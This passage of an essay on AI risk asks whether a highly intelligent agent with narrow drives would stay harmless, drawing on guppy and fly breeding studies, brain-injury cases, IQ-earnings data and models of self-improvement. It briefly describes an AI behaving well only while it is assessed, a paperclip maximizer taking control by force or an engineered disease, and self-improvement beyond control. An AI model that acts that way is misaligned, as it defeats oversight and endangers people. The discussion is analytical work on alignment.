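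When someone else directs the agent, more intelligence almost always means a larger effect, just as a better safe-cracker opens more safes. The exception is harm that the owner doesn't want, which a more intelligent agent can help avoid. If the squirrel's owner asked it to poison some rats, a clever squirrel would realise that the poison was going to reach the well. It might not warn the owner unless it expected a walnut, but an owner who rewarded warnings would have fewer accidents. The squirrel's intelligence would also help an owner who wanted to poison the well.

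Selection works on bacteria, so it can make a population more selfish even if its members aren't intelligent. But intelligence makes inspection harder, because a capable AI, unlike a dog, might work out that it is being assessed for breeding and behave well until the assessment was over. The share of selfish systems that breeders caught could then fall below one in eleven. Breeders could use equally clever AI systems as inspectors, but they would first have to make sure that the inspectors didn't have the same tendency.

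## What limits clever animals: drives, bodies or culture

Biologists have bred guppies with bigger brains and fruit flies that learn faster. They chose the parents only by brain size or learning and did not try to change what the animals wanted. These experiments are the closest anyone has come to making a squirrel ten times as intelligent, though their gains were tiny by comparison.

According to the squirrel argument, clever animals change the world little partly because they want very little. But brains also use a lot of energy, flippers can't hold tools, and an animal that learns nothing from earlier generations has to start from scratch. If those other limits are the main reason clever animals change so little, then animals are weak evidence about a mind that has narrow drives but none of the other limits.

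### Guppies with bigger brains

For *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015), Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains. They couldn't weigh the brain of a living fish, so they let each pair breed first, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. Out of every 75 pairs, they bred one line from the offspring of the 15 with the largest brains for their body size, and another from the offspring of the 15 with the smallest. After two generations, the lines differed by 9 percent in brain size but not in body size.

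The team then trained each female to expect food beside a card with either two or four symbols. When the team showed the cards without food, the large-brained females were better at swimming to the right one. Healy and Rowe suggested that these fish might have been hungrier and so had more practice. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that every fish had eaten every day, and that large-brained females were no keener to feed than the others.

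Large-brained male guppies did no better than small-brained males on the card test. Male guppies care less about food than females do, so Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) built a maze with a female at the end and sent 36 males through it once a day for two weeks. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* reports that both groups were about equally slow on the first day, but over the last three days large-brained males averaged 47 seconds and small-brained males 86.

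This fits the squirrel argument's claim that an agent uses its intelligence only for things it wants. The evidence would be stronger if the team had changed only the reward, but they also replaced a counting task with a maze, and large-brained males may just be better at mazes. A bigger brain also doesn't improve everything. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* reports that finding from an experiment on 96 females from the seventh generation.

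For the survival experiment, the team put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams, with equal numbers of large- and small-brained fish. Once the guppies had settled in, the team added a pike cichlid, which eats guppies, to each stream. Thirteen weeks later, 50.2 percent of the large-brained females had survived, compared with 43.6 percent of the small-brained ones. Among males, the figures were 38.3 and 40.0 percent, too close to count as a difference. Kotrschal and colleagues suspect that large-brained males lost any advantage because they are more colourful and so easier to see.

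If the risk was the same every week, a small-brained female guppy had about a 6.2 percent chance of dying in any given week and a large-brained female about 5.2 percent. At those rates they would survive for about 16 and 19 weeks on average. An ordinary guppy could therefore be much safer than it is, and a slightly better brain gives it about three more weeks of life without changing its drives. The claim that modest drives need only modest intelligence is false for a guppy that lives with a cichlid.

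More intelligence may well bring little benefit to an animal in a safe tank with plenty of food. For *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept guppies bred for large or small brains alone in such tanks until they died. The small-brained fish lived for 1,274 days on average and the large-brained fish for 1,044. With no predators to avoid, the larger brain brought no visible benefit but still used energy.

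### Flies that learn faster

*Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (Mery and Kawecki, 2002) describes a longer breeding experiment, which lasted 51 generations. In each generation, the flies could lay their eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the jellies contained quinine, which flies find bitter but can't smell. Later the researchers offered both jellies without quinine, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the one that hadn't been bitter. They alternated which fruit was bitter between generations, so an inborn preference for one fruit didn't help.

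By about the fifteenth generation, the flies were clearly better at avoiding the jelly that had been bitter. Flies from unselected populations could reach similar scores, but they needed more training and forgot most of what they had learned within an hour. The selected flies still remembered after three hours.

The selected flies also did better at a task that nobody had bred them for. *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, a review by Kawecki, describes a test in which flies smelled an odour while a machine shook their tube violently, then chose between that odour and another. The selected flies were better at avoiding the odour that had come with the shaking, and they remembered it better the next day. Selection on one narrow task had produced a more general ability. This mildly supports Yudkowsky's view that it is hard to get one intellectual skill without related ones, although both tasks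 involved linking a smell with something unpleasant.

### What a brain costs

Flies can evolve better learning in a year or two. Kawecki's explanation for why they hadn't already done so is that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. When larvae had to compete for scarce food with a standard strain of white-eyed flies, ordinary flies made up about 80 percent of the survivors. Fast learners competing against the same strain made up only about 55 percent. The fast learners also died younger, by 15 percent for females and 10 percent for males.

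The trade-off also works in the other direction. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning ability and longevity* that young flies from populations bred for long life learned almost 40 percent less well. Guppies with bigger brains have fewer offspring, and their guts are smaller, by 8 percent in females and 20 percent in males. The females also grow more slowly at first.

Not every species gives up so much. According to *What are the costs of learning?*, parasitoid wasps bred to learn quickly lived as long and carried as many eggs as other wasps. But their learning declined once the researchers stopped selecting for it, which suggests some small hidden drawback. The palaeoanthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped to develop the theory that large brains evolved at the expense of other organs, told National Geographic in *scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big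 brains* that she was wary of extending the guppy results to other species.

Quick learning may sometimes be a disadvantage in itself. *The quick are the dead* describes pheasants that learned an association and then had to learn its opposite. The birds that were slow to switch survived longer after release into the wild. The reason isn't clear, but a pheasant might be safer if it keeps avoiding a place where it once met a fox, even if the fox hasn't been there lately.

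The brain's need for food matters for the squirrel argument because selection tends to remove extra intelligence that uses a lot of food and adds few surviving offspring. We should therefore expect few animals to have much more intelligence than they can use, whatever their drives are like. This makes the absence of brilliant, contented squirrels weak evidence about how one would behave.

### Whether the drives stayed the same

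Nobody bred the guppies for appetite or courage, but either could have changed anyway. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency, and juvenile growth*, Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015) tested appetite by counting the food pellets the fish ate. Large-brained females ate about 47 pellets each at a sitting and small-brained females about 37. But the experiment used only 12 tanks, and results varied so much between them that chance could easily explain the gap. There is no good evidence that a bigger brain made the fish hungrier, though the experiment could have missed a moderate increase.

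Guppies with larger brains did seem bolder. For *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) filmed single guppies in a bare white arena about the size of a dinner plate. Large-brained fish calmed down sooner and explored more, and the females spent more time in the open middle. Large-brained fish also released less of the stress hormone cortisol when confined in a brightly lit beaker.

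The breeding may have changed the fishes' motives as a side effect. Alternatively, the large-brained fish may have been just as keen to stay alive but worked out sooner that the arena was harmless. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues, 2015) provides some evidence for the second interpretation, because large-brained females shown a model predator didn't behave as generally fearless fish would. They spent less time on inspection, a risky habit of swimming up to a predator to look at it. In pairs they stayed further away from the model, but in groups of four they soon got used to it.

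Large-brained guppies were also slower to eat an unfamiliar food, so better understanding doesn't explain all of their behaviour. Kotrschal and colleagues put this slowness down to less flexible habits. But if the large-brained fish were calmer because they understood more, a desire for safety can become easier to satisfy as an animal's understanding grows. A cleverer squirrel might worry about more distant dangers, such as asteroids, but it might also realise that a plastic bag blowing across the lawn is harmless.

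### The wasp at its burrow

Discussions of instinct often include a story about a digger wasp of the genus Sphex. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls it inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is underground, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the best-known version, an experimenter moves the cricket forty times and the wasp never takes it straight in. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is completely mechanical.

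*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the tale of the endlessly repeating wasp to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre. In 1879, Fabre reported that when he moved a wasp's cricket while she inspected her burrow, she brought it back and inspected the burrow again, forty times over. When he tried this on another colony, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Later researchers also got mixed results, and endless repetition was never the standard outcome, but writers kept telling the simpler version for decades.

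The real wasps suggest that an animal with a brain smaller than a pinhead can change its routine and still want the same thing. The wasps in Fabre's second colony stopped inspecting the burrow but still wanted the cricket inside it. The simpler version instead encourages people to think of a drive as a fixed routine that a brilliant wasp would see as pointless and abandon for something better.

### Birds in new countries and bears with boxes

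Records of birds that people released outside their native range suggest that intelligence remains useful beyond a low level. *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (Sol, Duncan and colleagues, 2005) reports, from more than 600 such releases, that species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. These species also tended to be the ones that find new foods or new ways of feeding, which suggests that they survived by solving problems. Kotrschal and colleagues list similar findings for introduced mammals and reptiles, though not for fish.

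Comparisons between species are weaker evidence than breeding experiments, because large-brained birds may differ from other birds in ways that nobody measured. But if the result holds, intelligence can increase a species' impact without making any individual more ambitious. A bird that learns to open milk bottles is only looking for food, but if enough of its relatives can do the same, the species may spread through a city. Beavers spread in South America with little ingenuity, so a species can also have a large impact without much intelligence.

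*Brain size predicts problem-solving ability in mammalian carnivores* (Benson-Amram, Dantzer and colleagues, 2016) reports a more direct test of problem-solving. The researchers gave 140 zoo animals from 39 species a bolted metal box with food inside, sized to suit the animal. Thirty-five percent of the animals opened the door. Bears did best, with a success rate of nearly 70 percent, while none of the meerkats and mongooses succeeded. Species with larger brains for their body size did better.

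The team expected animals with nimble paws to have an advantage, but dexterity didn't predict success, perhaps because a simple bolt takes little dexterity to open. The experiment also tested only whether an animal could get food it already wanted. Nobody knows whether a bear that could open any such box would look for other things to open.

### Large brains without tools

A sperm whale's brain weighs about eight kilograms, roughly six times as much as a human's. But whales can't light fires underwater or hold a chisel, so their bodies would keep them from building an empire long before a lack of ambition did.

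Elephants are harder to explain in this way, because an elephant's trunk can lift a log or pick up a single leaf, and its brain is about three times as heavy as ours. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reports that the brain of one African elephant had 257 billion neurons, about three times the human number. But nearly 98 percent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The cerebral cortex, which handles most of what we think of as reasoning, had 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a human. So elephants may be less intelligent than the size of their brains suggests.

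Chimpanzees have hands, and some of them crack nuts using unmodified stones as hammers. They also learn such skills from each other, as do several other species. But they seem to have little or no cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it learned until the result is beyond anything one individual could invent.

### Toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues compared 105 children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They chose children too young to have learned to read or started school. The children and apes all took the same long set of tests. Some tests were about physical things, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were about social things, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

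| | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% correct | 74% correct |
| Chimpanzees | 68% correct | 36% correct |
| Orangutans | 59% correct | 33% correct |

The children were ahead in only one column, but they should have been ahead in both if people were more intelligent than apes in every way. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that skills for learning from others set young humans apart, and that these skills later give them access to all their culture's knowledge.

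The comparison may have favoured the children, because a human always gave the tests. The children could also sit near a parent and understand some speech, while the apes had to read the gestures of another species. The children tested were toddlers. By the age of ten, children are far ahead of any chimpanzee on physical problems as well, though by then they have had years of help from other people.

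In Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten's *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees and Children* (2005), a person demonstrated how to open a box to get a reward, including some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent, so that anyone could see which steps were useless, young chimpanzees left those steps out, while children aged three and four copied them all.

Many useful human practices contain steps whose purpose nobody can see, and a learner who skips every step that seems pointless will lose some of those practices. The chimpanzees' behaviour therefore has a drawback, although it looks more sensible than the children's. The chimpanzees wanted only what was in the box, while the children seemed to want to do what the adult was doing as well as get the reward. This means culture and drives are not wholly separate explanations. If Ngo is right that small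 differences in motivation made humans good at learning from each other, a squirrel with no interest in other squirrels would lack culture because its drives are narrow.

### A hundred times as clever

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their power much more to culture than to individual intelligence. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived there comfortably, partly on flour from a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills made nardoo flour too, but without the full preparation, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Both men died despite eating plenty of it. A third man, John King, moved in with the Yandruwandha and survived.

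Henrich also uses a simple model to compare intelligence with sociability. In a population he calls the Geniuses, each individual has a 1 in 10 chance of coming up with a certain invention in a lifetime, and has one friend to learn from. Among the Butterflies, the chance is only 1 in 1,000, but each has ten friends. Anyone who fails to invent it has a one-half chance of learning it from each friend who knows it. If *a* is the chance of inventing it alone and *n* is the number of friends, the share *p* who end up with the invention settles where

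p = a + (1 − a) × (1 − (1 − p/2)^n)

This gives 18 percent for the Geniuses and 99.9 percent for the Butterflies, so the Butterflies do far better even though each Genius is a hundred times as inventive.

The result depends on how inventive the Geniuses are. If each had a 99 percent chance of making the invention alone, friends would hardly matter. The squirrel may be closer to this case, since it is supposed to be far cleverer than any human and might have worked out what was wrong with the nardoo. But most technology depends on a long series of inventions. An inventor with a 99 percent chance at each step and nobody to learn from would complete a hundred steps only 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). A superhuman squirrel could probably invent a better nest alone, but it might still need other squirrels to build a steelworks.

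### What carries over to a designed mind

Some writers think the limits on animal brains also apply to AI. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, and Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, have argued that a mind can't be good at everything, because getting better at one kind of thinking makes it worse at others. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that most of the known trade-offs come from biology. A human brain has to stay cool, fit through a birth canal and run on the food a person can eat. Its neurons are already so small that they would start to fire at random if they shrank much further. The post also notes that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, which is the opposite of what Kelly and Hoel's argument implies.

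This is a good reason not to treat the human brain as the upper limit of intelligence. It leaves open how far a designed mind could go, since computers also need energy and cooling. But an animal has to find the food for its own brain, while a company can buy electricity for an AI system even if the system's own goals would never justify the expense. The company might use a brilliant model for a task as simple as sorting invoices because it already has the model. Engineers might therefore make millions of minds with far more intelligence than their drives can use, though such minds would be rare in nature.

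Bodies and culture also limit AI systems less than they limit animals. A program has no hands, but it can operate machines or pay people to do things. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of what culture took thousands of years to build up. When one system learns a skill, its developers can copy the skill exactly, so its spread doesn't depend on having many teachers who each often fail to pass it on.

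The modest lives of elephants don't show that an AI with modest drives would be equally harmless. Several things limit what an elephant does, and its drives may not be the most important of them. Without the other limits, only its drives would restrain it.

The male guppies are better evidence, because they learned the maze when the reward was a female but showed no benefit from their bigger brains when it was food. If the reward made the difference, bodily limits such as guts, fins or birth canals don't explain it, and the same could happen in a machine. It would also mean that a test with the wrong reward can underestimate an animal's ability.

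## When returns to ability level off: weak motives or hard problems

A squirrel that never leaves its garden may have everything it wants there, or it may have tried for years to get into the garden next door and failed. Someone watching might not be able to tell which. But if the squirrel suddenly became far more intelligent, it would soon get over the fence, unless it was already content where it was.

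The guppy experiments suggested that such cases can be told apart by changing the motive and seeing whether the animal does better. A second test is to change the animal's intelligence and leave the motive alone. Together, these tests separate three reasons why an agent's results might stop improving.

| Why results stop improving | Effect of a stronger motive | Effect of much more intelligence |
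|---|---|---|
| The agent wants no more | Large | Small |
| The problem is too hard for this agent | Small | Large, if the gain is big enough |
| The outcome depends on chance or on facts nobody can get | Small | Small |

Nobody can make a person ten times as intelligent, but some brain injuries remove most of a person's motivation and leave much of their intelligence intact.

### Able people who do nothing

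In 1981, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described a 25-year-old businessman who had become almost completely inactive after a wasp sting led to brain damage. Schmidt, Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues recount in *Disconnecting force from money* (2008) that the man lay awake on his bed for hours, asking no questions and taking no interest in anyone. When others prompted him, he could still play bridge at a high level.

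Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, define this condition as a loss of spontaneous action, thought or feeling that outside stimulation can completely reverse. It follows damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help start actions. Bernard Baars's review *Empty mind* (2002) repeats some of their cases. One man stood with his hands on a lawn mower for 45 minutes, unable to begin, until his son told him to move. Another lay in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette in his mouth and said he was waiting for a light.

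Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, gives a fuller account of a 60-year-old university professor. He had been a respected scholar who sometimes started work at three in the morning and still had energy for gardening, reading and fine cooking. Within a few weeks he lost interest in all of it. Scans showed several tiny strokes on both sides of his brain, mainly in the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia. He got up because he felt he ought to, and ate on principle, without appetite. He occasionally taught, as a routine, and still went to board meetings but never spoke first.

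His doctors followed him for more than seven years, and he never started a conversation with his neurologist. He would sit facing the neurologist in silence until the neurologist asked the first question, then answer it briefly and well. If the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had had no thoughts at all. He didn't seem sad, bored or anxious.

The professor's memory was intact and his general intellectual level was still high, but he did very badly on a test that involved sorting cards by a rule the examiner didn't reveal. After 50 attempts he hadn't found the first rule. His low score might mean that he had lost some ability to reason flexibly, or only that he no longer came up with ideas to try.

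Other patients' results are also mixed. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) reported normal intellectual capacities in three patients. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) notes that many patients also have trouble with planning and self-control, though some don't. According to Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*, patients pass intelligence tests if the examiner keeps urging them on. A normal score therefore shows what a patient can do when someone else supplies the motivation.

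The Mr. M of that title dived into his swimming pool, took a couple of strokes, stopped and sank. He knew that he was drowning and that a few strong kicks would bring him to the surface, but he couldn't bring himself to make them. His daughter jumped in to save him, and seeing her was enough to make him swim up by himself. He turned out to have two large brain tumours, one pressing on his basal ganglia. If instrumental convergence held for every clever agent, knowing he was in danger should have been enough to make him save himself.

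Schmidt and colleagues investigated which part of motivation fails in patients with auto-activation deficit. They had 13 of these patients and 13 people with unmedicated Parkinson's disease squeeze a handgrip. The two groups did about equally well when told how hard to squeeze. When squeezing harder could win them money, the Parkinson's patients squeezed harder for larger sums, but the patients with auto-activation deficit did not. Both groups' skin responded similarly to the money, which suggests that the patients with auto-activation deficit registered its value, though skin response is a crude measure that stress can also affect. The injury seems to have broken the link between valuing a reward and working for it.

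If the researchers had varied only the money, they might have concluded that these patients couldn't squeeze any harder. So offering a bigger reward is not always a good test of whether weak motivation is the problem, and you may need to ask someone directly to find out what they can do.

Motivation can also return without much improvement in thinking. Riveros and colleagues followed a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart stopped after a heroin overdose. At first he did nothing without prompting and said his mind was completely empty. Between 15 months and three years after the overdose, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 percent, and he began choosing films and going shopping regularly. His memory and reasoning scores barely changed, and he still needed help with anything complicated.

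These cases strongly support the first step of the squirrel argument, that intelligence doesn't supply motives. They are weaker evidence about an agent with a few strong drives, because the professor had almost no working motives. The squirrel strongly wants nuts and would certainly have got itself out of the pool.

### Clever people and their pay

Among healthy people, researchers usually can't separate motive from ability so clearly. They can only compare test scores with what people later do.

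Sweden used to test the cognitive ability of nearly all its young men for military service. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the scores of about 59,000 men with their later wages. Better-paid men had higher scores on average, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers as saying that extreme success is more likely to come from "family resources or luck" than from ability.

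An IQ above 115 may still raise a man's pay, because the study measured how clever high earners are, not how much clever men earn. Suppose 10 men in 1,000 are brilliant and each has a 20 percent chance of a top salary, while each of the other 990 has a 2 percent chance. We would expect about 2 brilliant men and 20 others among the top earners. About nine in ten top earners would not be brilliant, even though brilliance makes a top salary ten times as likely.

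Luck can even make average ability lower at the very top than just below it. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu in which early success makes later success more likely. Extremely able people succeed so often anyway that a lucky start adds little to their results. Moderately able people are much more common, and a few of them have a long run of luck. If that luck improves their results enough, they outnumber the extremely able at the top.

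The results from Finland and Norway differ from Sweden's. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö studied more than 350,000 men in each country and found that test scores rose most steeply among the highest earners, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), Terviö also examined how earnings varied with test scores in the Finnish data. Men with higher scores earned more across the whole range, and the relationship became slightly steeper near the top. Terviö calls the contrast with Sweden a mystery.

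One possible explanation is motivation on the day of the test. Terviö points out that men who don't care about a test produce less reliable scores. If Sweden's future top earners tried less hard on the test than other men, and Finland's did not, this could flatten the curve in Sweden alone.

Motivation also affects what people do with their ability. The Finnish army gave its conscripts a 218-question personality test covering traits including self-confidence and the motivation to lead. Men who did well on it tended to do well on the ability test too (the correlation was 0.41), and scores on both tests rose with earnings in a very similar way. So part of the apparent return to intelligence may be a return to ambition. A very intelligent man may also earn less than he could because he mainly wants to study beetles. And if some people stop seeking higher pay once they have enough, earnings could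 level off even though more ability would still have helped them earn more.

Army tests also distinguish poorly between very able people. On the nine-point scale used in both countries, the top score covers everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above average, or about 4 percent of men. Terviö found much the same curve with a finer measure, but tests of this kind aren't designed to rank the most able. Wai (2014) cites an estimate that one third of the range of ability lies within the top 1 percent.

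The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971 to look at this group. Researchers gave children of about 12 or 13 a university entrance exam, hard enough to show differences that ordinary school tests miss, and followed them for decades. Even within the top 1 percent, the highest scorers later earned more doctorates and produced more patents and scientific publications than lower scorers. This suggests that in difficult work, extra ability remains useful well beyond the level where the Swedish curve flattened. But a 12-year-old who does algebra for fun will probably score higher and is also more likely to be doing mathematics at 40, so researchers can't easily tell how much of the later achievement comes from ability and how much from enjoyment.

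### Problems that resist thought

Hanania, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, argues that most problems are either too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to make much difference. Past some modest level, more intelligence doesn't help anyone understand that five times five is twenty-five. On a very hard problem, such as how the United States could bring democracy to China, he expects someone with an IQ of 120 to give a more sensible answer than someone with an IQ of 80, but he isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything. He thinks no intelligence on any scale we are used to could get Xi Jinping to resign, move to America and dream of playing for the Kansas City Chiefs.

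Hanania, who calls himself a complete novice on AI, thinks societies are too complicated to simulate well. A program can master chess by playing against itself because the games it simulates are real chess games. But a simulation of a country is only a guess, and testing it properly would take some control over the real country. Complexity also grows faster than the number of people. A party of *n* guests contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the guests from three to six raises the number of pairs from 3 to 15.

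Hanania concludes that an AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips might decide that world domination was too difficult and uncertain, and settle for making its company more efficient. This AI would behave much like the contented squirrel, but it would still want the whole planet, and a new invention or a careless government could suddenly change its behaviour. Hard problems are therefore a less reliable safeguard than satisfied drives. The AI might also find another way to reach its goal if one plan was too hard. One of Hanania's readers objected that it might not need to understand politics at all, because it could take control by force, for example with an engineered disease.

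Hanania's comparison between IQs of 120 and 160 is an impression, not a measurement. It also covers only the human range, in which about one person in 11 has an IQ of at least 120 and about one in 30,000 reaches 160. In a later email discussion with the psychologist Steven Pinker, Hanania suggested that arguments about the *g* factor had encouraged people to put animals, humans and machines on one scale of intelligence. The *g* factor is the general ability that psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If he is right that no such scale exists, we can't extrapolate from the difference between 120 and 160 to what a machine could do. But that also makes it harder to conclude that a machine would gain as little from more intelligence as a person would.

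In the Idle Words talk that describes his idle roommate, Maciej Cegłowski gives more examples of intelligence failing. Stephen Hawking, he says, could not have talked his cat into a carrier, however much he knew about cats. He describes Einstein as burly enough to try force, but says physics wouldn't help him and the cat would have a fair chance. In his last example, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns against emus in the 1930s to help struggling farmers. The emus scattered, and the army gave up.

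A stronger motive might have changed some of these results. Most owners would somehow get a cat into its carrier if it needed an urgent operation. The Australian army sent only a handful of men, and would presumably have sent more if the country had really feared the emus. But Cegłowski also points out that an AI on a server would at first have to get what it wanted by talking to people, and being much cleverer than someone doesn't guarantee that you can persuade them.

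Other outcomes may be unpredictable for any mind. In a 2026 Asia Times article, the economist Noah Smith discusses Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to the limit set by chance. If a candidate has a 60 percent chance of winning, given everything anyone could find out, even a perfect forecaster who backs that candidate has a 40 percent chance of being wrong.

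Smith also mentions chaos, where a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a large error in predicting the future. If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only about ten days, because 2^10 is roughly a thousand. A superhuman squirrel could plan for storms in general but might never know the date of next spring's worst one. Even if its desire for safety had no limit, extra intelligence might improve its forecasts only slightly.

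But an agent can sometimes influence an outcome it can't predict. Someone who wants a candidate to win may be able to run a better campaign without a perfect forecast, and a squirrel may be able to build a stronger nest without knowing when the storm will come. Smith himself thinks AI could transform the economy even if it never becomes much smarter than the smartest people, because it can run in many copies and find patterns too complicated for a human to hold in mind.

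### A problem that stayed open for 87 years

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if a function built from polynomials passes a certain test, another function built from polynomials can undo it. Mathematicians tried for decades to prove or disprove this without success. During that time, a graph of success against ability would have been flat at zero, from schoolchildren to the world's best mathematicians.

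In 2026, an AI model disproved the conjecture. Smith adds that Terence Tao, whom he calls the greatest living human mathematician, used AI to help him understand the solution.

The earlier model, in which the first steps of intelligence helped most, doesn't fit a problem like this. A better one might be an S-shaped curve, where the chance of success at intelligence level *i* is

1 / (1 + e^(d − i))

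and *d* is the problem's difficulty. For a problem with a difficulty of 20, the chances are as follows.

| Intelligence (i) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% |
| 12 | 0.03% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 25 | 99.3% |
| 30 | 99.995% |

Almost all of the gain comes between levels 12 and 25. Going from 10 to 12 or from 25 to 30 seems to achieve nothing. If IQs of 120 and 160 both lie near the bottom of such a curve for democracy in China, Hanania could be right about people but wrong about a more capable machine. But someone at the bottom can't tell from their own failures whether more ability would eventually help.

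Settling one conjecture is a narrow goal with a clear limit, but this conjecture was so hard that more ability than mathematicians had applied to it in 87 years was still useful. The AI model also didn't need to come up with the goal itself, just as the bridge player didn't need to suggest the game.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of success. A prover doesn't need to collect new facts about the world, has no opponent, and can fail thousands of times without doing harm. A computer can also check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean.

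Bringing democracy to China has almost none of these advantages. There is only one China to try it on, the results might take decades, and the people in power would resist. The success with the Jacobian conjecture is therefore weak evidence about whether greater intelligence could solve that problem. Some political work, such as finding a loophole in a tax law, is closer to mathematics because the text is available and others can check the reasoning.

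Persuasion probably lies in between. A fundraiser who sends different letters to a million people can find out within weeks which letter raises the most money, and a more capable system could learn faster from the replies. But people may grow suspicious, and rival fundraisers can copy the best letter. Hanania's example is much harder than most persuasion, because it requires making one particular man want something absurd. A campaign may need to persuade only one in every hundred voters, whichever they are, to change the result of a close election.

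## Whether such an agent would choose to become more intelligent

So far, the squirrel has been given its intelligence. Suppose instead that the garden shed contained a box of pills, each of which would make the squirrel one step more intelligent, and it could choose whether to take them. Many accounts of AI risk depend on what an agent would choose in such a case. In these accounts, an AI improves itself, uses its new ability to improve itself again, and soon becomes too capable for anyone to control.

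An agent might choose to become more intelligent because better decisions help with almost any goal, which is why Bostrom lists it as an instrumental goal. But he accepts that some agents would gain little from it. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is the difference between how well an agent does with it and how well it does without it. That value is never negative, but it is zero if the information wouldn't change any decision. A squirrel gains nothing by learning about metalworking if it will sleep in the same nest either way.

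Correcting faulty reasoning can also be a waste of effort. An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability can lose money to a clever bookmaker, much as one with circular preferences can. But an agent that never bets faces little risk of such losses, and may prefer not to spend effort making its beliefs consistent.

Some animals get rid of intelligence they no longer need. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

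He thinks an agent would value extra intelligence very highly if it had nearly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence, which might let it shape the whole future. The squirrel might have that chance, but its goals are too limited to meet the first condition.

### Where the squirrel would stop

In the earlier model, the squirrel's chance of dinner at intelligence level *i* was 1 − e^(−i). Now suppose that each step of intelligence costs it the equivalent of one percentage point of success, perhaps because a bigger brain needs more food. If *c* is the cost, another step pays when

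(1 − 1/e) × e^(−i) > c

Going from level 4 to level 5 raises the squirrel's chance of getting dinner by 1.2 percentage points, so it takes the pill. Going from level 5 to level 6 would add only 0.4 points, so it stops at level 5.

A smaller penalty per step raises the level at which the squirrel stops, but not by much. It stops at level 7 if the penalty is a tenth of a point, and at level 9 if it is a hundredth. The squirrel would always have a reason to take another pill only if there were no penalty.

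The squirrel's choice also depends on whether it loses points once or every day. If a pill made it miss a single dinner, the loss would average about 0.27 points a day over a year, and the squirrel would stop at level 6. If the loss were averaged over ten years, it would stop at level 8.

The effect of a harder goal is less obvious. If we again divide *i* by a difficulty *d*, the chance of success is 1 − e^(−i/d). An agent that starts at level 0 and loses one point per step then stops as follows.

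| Difficulty (d) | Level where the agent stops | Chance of success there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 99% |
| 10 | 23 | 90% |
| 50 | 35 | 50% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

Up to a certain difficulty, a harder goal gives the agent reason to become much more intelligent, though it settles for a lower chance of success. At a difficulty of 100, even the first step up in intelligence adds slightly less than one point, so the agent stays as it is.

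For goals with an S-shaped curve, like the open conjecture in mathematics, the agent may need to plan several steps together. Suppose the difficulty is 20 and the agent is at level 10. The next step would add less than a hundredth of a point, so an agent that considered only one step at a time would stay at level 10. But fifteen steps would use up 15 points and raise its chance of success from almost nothing to 99 percent. An agent that wanted only to settle one conjecture could have good reason to become far more intelligent.

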